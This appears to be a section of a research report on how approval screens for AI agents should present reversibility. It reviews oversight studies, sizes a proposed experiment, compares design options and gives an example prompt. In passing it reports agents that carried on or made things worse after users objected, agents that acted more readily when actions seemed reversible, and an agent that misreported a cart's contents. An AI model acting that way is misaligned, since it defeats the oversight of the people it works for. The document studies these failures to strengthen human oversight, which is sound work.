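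## What an approval screen should say about undoing an action

No published experiment appears to compare how closely reviewers check the same AI action with and without a reversibility label. Decisions about what to put on an approval screen therefore rest on studies of other kinds of information, and on guesses about how well their findings apply to reversibility.

The study closest to this question is *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TaskVM, an interface for supervising an agent that works across several applications. TaskVM marks each action as reversible, irreversible or compensatable, and lets users roll the work back to an earlier point. Thirty-seven people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise a replay of an agent's work. On a seven-point scale, they reported more trust with TaskVM (5.54 vs. 4.36) and felt better able to stop or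 correct the agent (5.56 vs. 4.63). Eleven people rolled work back a total of 17 times with TaskVM, and two people did so a total of four times with the chat interface.

The extra undoing is encouraging, because an undo option protects only people who use it. But the labels may have contributed little, because TaskVM also showed the current state of each application beside the values the user wanted. The study did not measure how carefully participants checked actions before approving them. When participants had to correct the agent's work themselves, 18 of 35 succeeded with each interface. Nobody succeeded with both, which is extremely unlikely by chance, so something in the design of the test may have determined who succeeded.

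Reversibility can also change what agents do. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which a tool gave agents incomplete information before they acted. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the researchers replaced the action with a reversible one. In the cost model from the first section, this raises p, the chance that a proposed action is bad, in the same cases where the reviewer has a reason to be less careful.

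### An experiment that would measure the effect

A direct test would vary the label separately from whether the action can actually be undone. Participants would supervise an agent tidying a company's shared files, knowing that they must keep certain folders. The agent would then propose removing one of those folders. Half the participants would see "can be undone" on the prompt, and the other half would see no label. Within each half, the command would move the folder to the trash for some people and delete it permanently for others. Anyone could find out which by opening the details. Part of each person's payment should depend on which files remain at the end, so that mistakes cost them money.

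The researchers would record how long people took, whether they opened the details and whether they refused. They would then show everyone the resulting files and record who restored the folder, because a label could do no harm even if people caught fewer bad actions before approving them, provided they undid more of them afterwards. Suppose 17% of people refuse the bad action without a label and 12% refuse it with one. If the folder is in the trash and people without the label restore it after 20% of their mistaken approvals, those with the label need to restore it after about 25% of theirs to do equally well. If the command deleted the folder permanently, nobody can restore it, and people with the label have approved five more bad actions in every hundred.

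Such a study has to be large. If d₁ and d₂ are the detection rates in two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

7.85 × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] ÷ (d₁ − d₂)².

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level. In the table, 17% is the detection rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, and 60% is roughly the share of excess actions that Yan's participants blocked when they decided on every action.

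| Detection without a label | Detection with a label | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15% | about 5,300 |
| 17% | 12% | about 770 |
| 17% | 7% | about 160 |
| 60% | 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% | 50% | about 385 |

The study needs four groups, about 3,100 people in total, to detect a drop from 17% to 12% separately for reversible and permanent actions. Even Anthropic's 1,053 testers, split into two equal groups, would have been enough to detect only a drop from 17% to about 11% or lower.

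Planting several errors per person would reduce the number of people needed per group. With four errors each, and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results on different errors, about 370 people per group would be enough. But people who encounter errors often may stay more alert than they would at work. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where half the requests were bad, and expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare.

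### What happened when screens showed more

Their study is still the best evidence that the content of an approval screen affects what people approve. The table gives the results for all four screens, each shown to 20 volunteers.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
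| The description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Those, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Spelling out the combined effect reduced bad approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps: people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens. They also rated their workload higher with those screens, at 43 or 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description.

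The volunteers always saw a correct description of the consequence, which a real system would have to work out. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built for this identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The researchers recommend testing whether reviewers notice when the description is wrong.

A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants missed small errors in the long record of the agent's steps. One person ordering food read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the cart contained only two.

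The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with one called a specification. For the third study, the researchers designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with this screen, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher with the new screen.

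The third study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason for caution about adding undo information. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A tidy recovery plan might reassure reviewers in the same way, by making the wrong action look well managed.

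In *When Should Users Check?*, a study of the timing of checks, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task with a check only at the end and with checks along the way, at points chosen to minimise the total time. If they found an error, the agent redid its work from that step. The average time was 265 seconds with a check only at the end and 229 seconds with checks along the way.

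Checks along the way cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong midway, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each check took 38% less time, because people only had to look at the latest steps. The researchers placed the checks to suit an agent that would finish a whole task without error only about a third of the time, so the checks would help less with a more reliable agent. The agent could also redo any step. If a step can't be undone, the check has to come before it, even if that slows the task.

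Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as shopping, although the agent often failed at those too. A label that makes an action sound unimportant could likewise lead people to neglect checking it.

### The design options

The simplest option is to label each action as reversible or irreversible. The label takes a second to read, and reviewers often can't work this out from a raw command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends adjusting human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, which reviewers can do only if they know whether the action is reversible. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people described checking less when the stakes seemed low, so a label would probably affect how carefully they check.

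That is also the main argument against it, because Waghmare and Sufi's review kept only one of 31 "restorable" labels. The review also left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence, so a label needs a third value, "unknown". People approving an action with that label should treat it as permanent until somebody finds out whether it can be undone.

Reviewers may not read even an accurate label. If 0.8% of requests were irreversible, reviewers would see "can be undone" 124 times for every "permanent", and might stop reading the label before a "permanent" one appeared. For example, the code reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed requested changes in 11.2% of the first tenth of their reviews, but in 5.6% of the last tenth. Marking only the permanent actions would make the mark stand out, but reviewers might then assume that they can undo any unmarked action.

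People may also appreciate a warning without acting on it. In the *Safety Nudges* (2026) field study of warnings in AI chat, users rated 70% of the warnings about possible false statements as helpful and said they verified important or doubtful claims more often. But direct scrutiny did not rise significantly, and most conversations continued without any explicit response to the warning. Knowing about risks doesn't guarantee care either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who were aware of security or privacy problems were more likely than others to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they used agents more.

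An approval screen should say how the action can be undone, by when and by whom. A reviewer who reads "Priya can restore this until 4 January" can check whether that is true, notice if Priya is away, and see that a mistake would create work for her. The undo method should work without the agent's cooperation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures, including 42 in which an attempt to stop the agent or take over did not restore control. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected.

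The strongest objection is moral hazard: people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users may monitor their agents less if others operate a system for reversing mistakes, and suggests charging users part of the cost. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies the idea to agents, and proposes that each recovery lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it. An approval screen can't determine who pays, but a prominent promise of recovery could make the moral hazard worse.

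A designer could instead show only the consequence, such as which files will disappear and who uses them. This keeps the reviewer's attention on whether the action should happen. It also has the best experimental support, although the experiments support showing more facts, not leaving out the label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with a check when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. The drawback of this design is that someone who approves a mistake may not learn that they have 30 days to correct it. Reviewers would also spend as much time on harmless, reversible changes as on permanent ones with similar consequences.

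Asking only about irreversible actions avoids most prompts and, if Shi and DiFranzo are right, saves people's attention for the rest. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar approach in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which lets agents read without asking and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also favours reserving prompts for consequential actions, but calls the right number of prompts an open research question.

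This option has two weaknesses. First, fewer prompts may not make people more careful, since Yan's participants did not refuse more excess actions when they saw 10 prompts instead of 18. Second, a classification error removes the check entirely. Yan separately had an AI model sort 120 tools by what they do, and simulated rules that blocked one kind of action at a time. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

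The remaining option is to schedule a check before the undo window closes. Microsoft's *Remind of consequences of a past action and ask for reconfirmation* describes a screen that explains the current effects of an earlier action and offers to keep or undo it. Such a check directly raises q, the chance that somebody notices the error and undoes it in time. It also builds on what people say they already do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they checked its reasoning or logs. But a daily reminder can become as routine as an approval prompt, and it comes too late if the action is permanent or the agent has already built on its effects.

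On present evidence, a label that says only "reversible" seems the weakest choice, because it encourages reviewers to take less care and gives them nothing to check. A better default would be to show together what the action will do and how to recover from it, schedule a later check for actions that somebody can still undo, and let routine edits through without a prompt. No study has tested this combination, so a company that adopts it should plant harmless test errors and measure how many its reviewers catch.

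### One prompt, written twice

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out a shared folder. A poor prompt might look like this:

> **Allow the agent to run cleanup.py on /shared/reports?**
>
> This action is reversible.
>
> Allow · Always allow · Deny

A better one gives the reviewer a chance to spot the mistake:

> **Move 42 files from Team Reports to the trash?**
>
> You asked: "Clear out the old drafts. Keep anything we sent to clients."
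>
> You emailed three of these files to clients: Q2 Summary, Q3 Summary and Pricing.
>
> Eight colleagues use this folder and will lose access to all 42 files.
>
> To undo: Priya Shah, who manages the shared drive, can restore the files until 4 January. You can't restore them yourself.
>
> You will get a reminder to check the removed files on 14 December.
>
> See all 42 files · Move 42 files · Keep all files

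The second prompt takes longer to read, so it suits only actions that could do real damage.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The title describes the effect instead of naming a script | A reviewer can't tell from the name "cleanup.py" what will happen to the files. The software should take the number from the command itself, since the agent's own account may be wrong. |
| The user's instruction appears word for word | Hossain and colleagues recommend this so that people judge the action against what they asked for and not against a vague memory of it. |
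| The prompt names the three files sent to clients | These are the likely mistake, and few people would find them in a list of 42. The link to the full list lets the reviewer look for others that the software missed. |
| It mentions the eight colleagues | Restoring the files later won't give back the time that colleagues lose while the files are missing. |
| A person, a method and a date replace "reversible" | The reviewer learns that undoing the action depends on Priya, and can ask her before approving if she will be available. |
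| It sets a date for a later check | The reminder comes three weeks before the deadline, which leaves time for somebody to miss a file and for Priya to restore it. |
| "Always allow" has gone | One click could have approved every future run of the script, whatever it deleted. AWS advises limiting standing permission to a specific command or resource, and excluding higher-risk actions or asking again at intervals. |
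| The buttons name the outcome | "Allow" looks the same on every prompt, so people can click it out of habit. "Move 42 files" gives them one more chance to notice what they are approving. |
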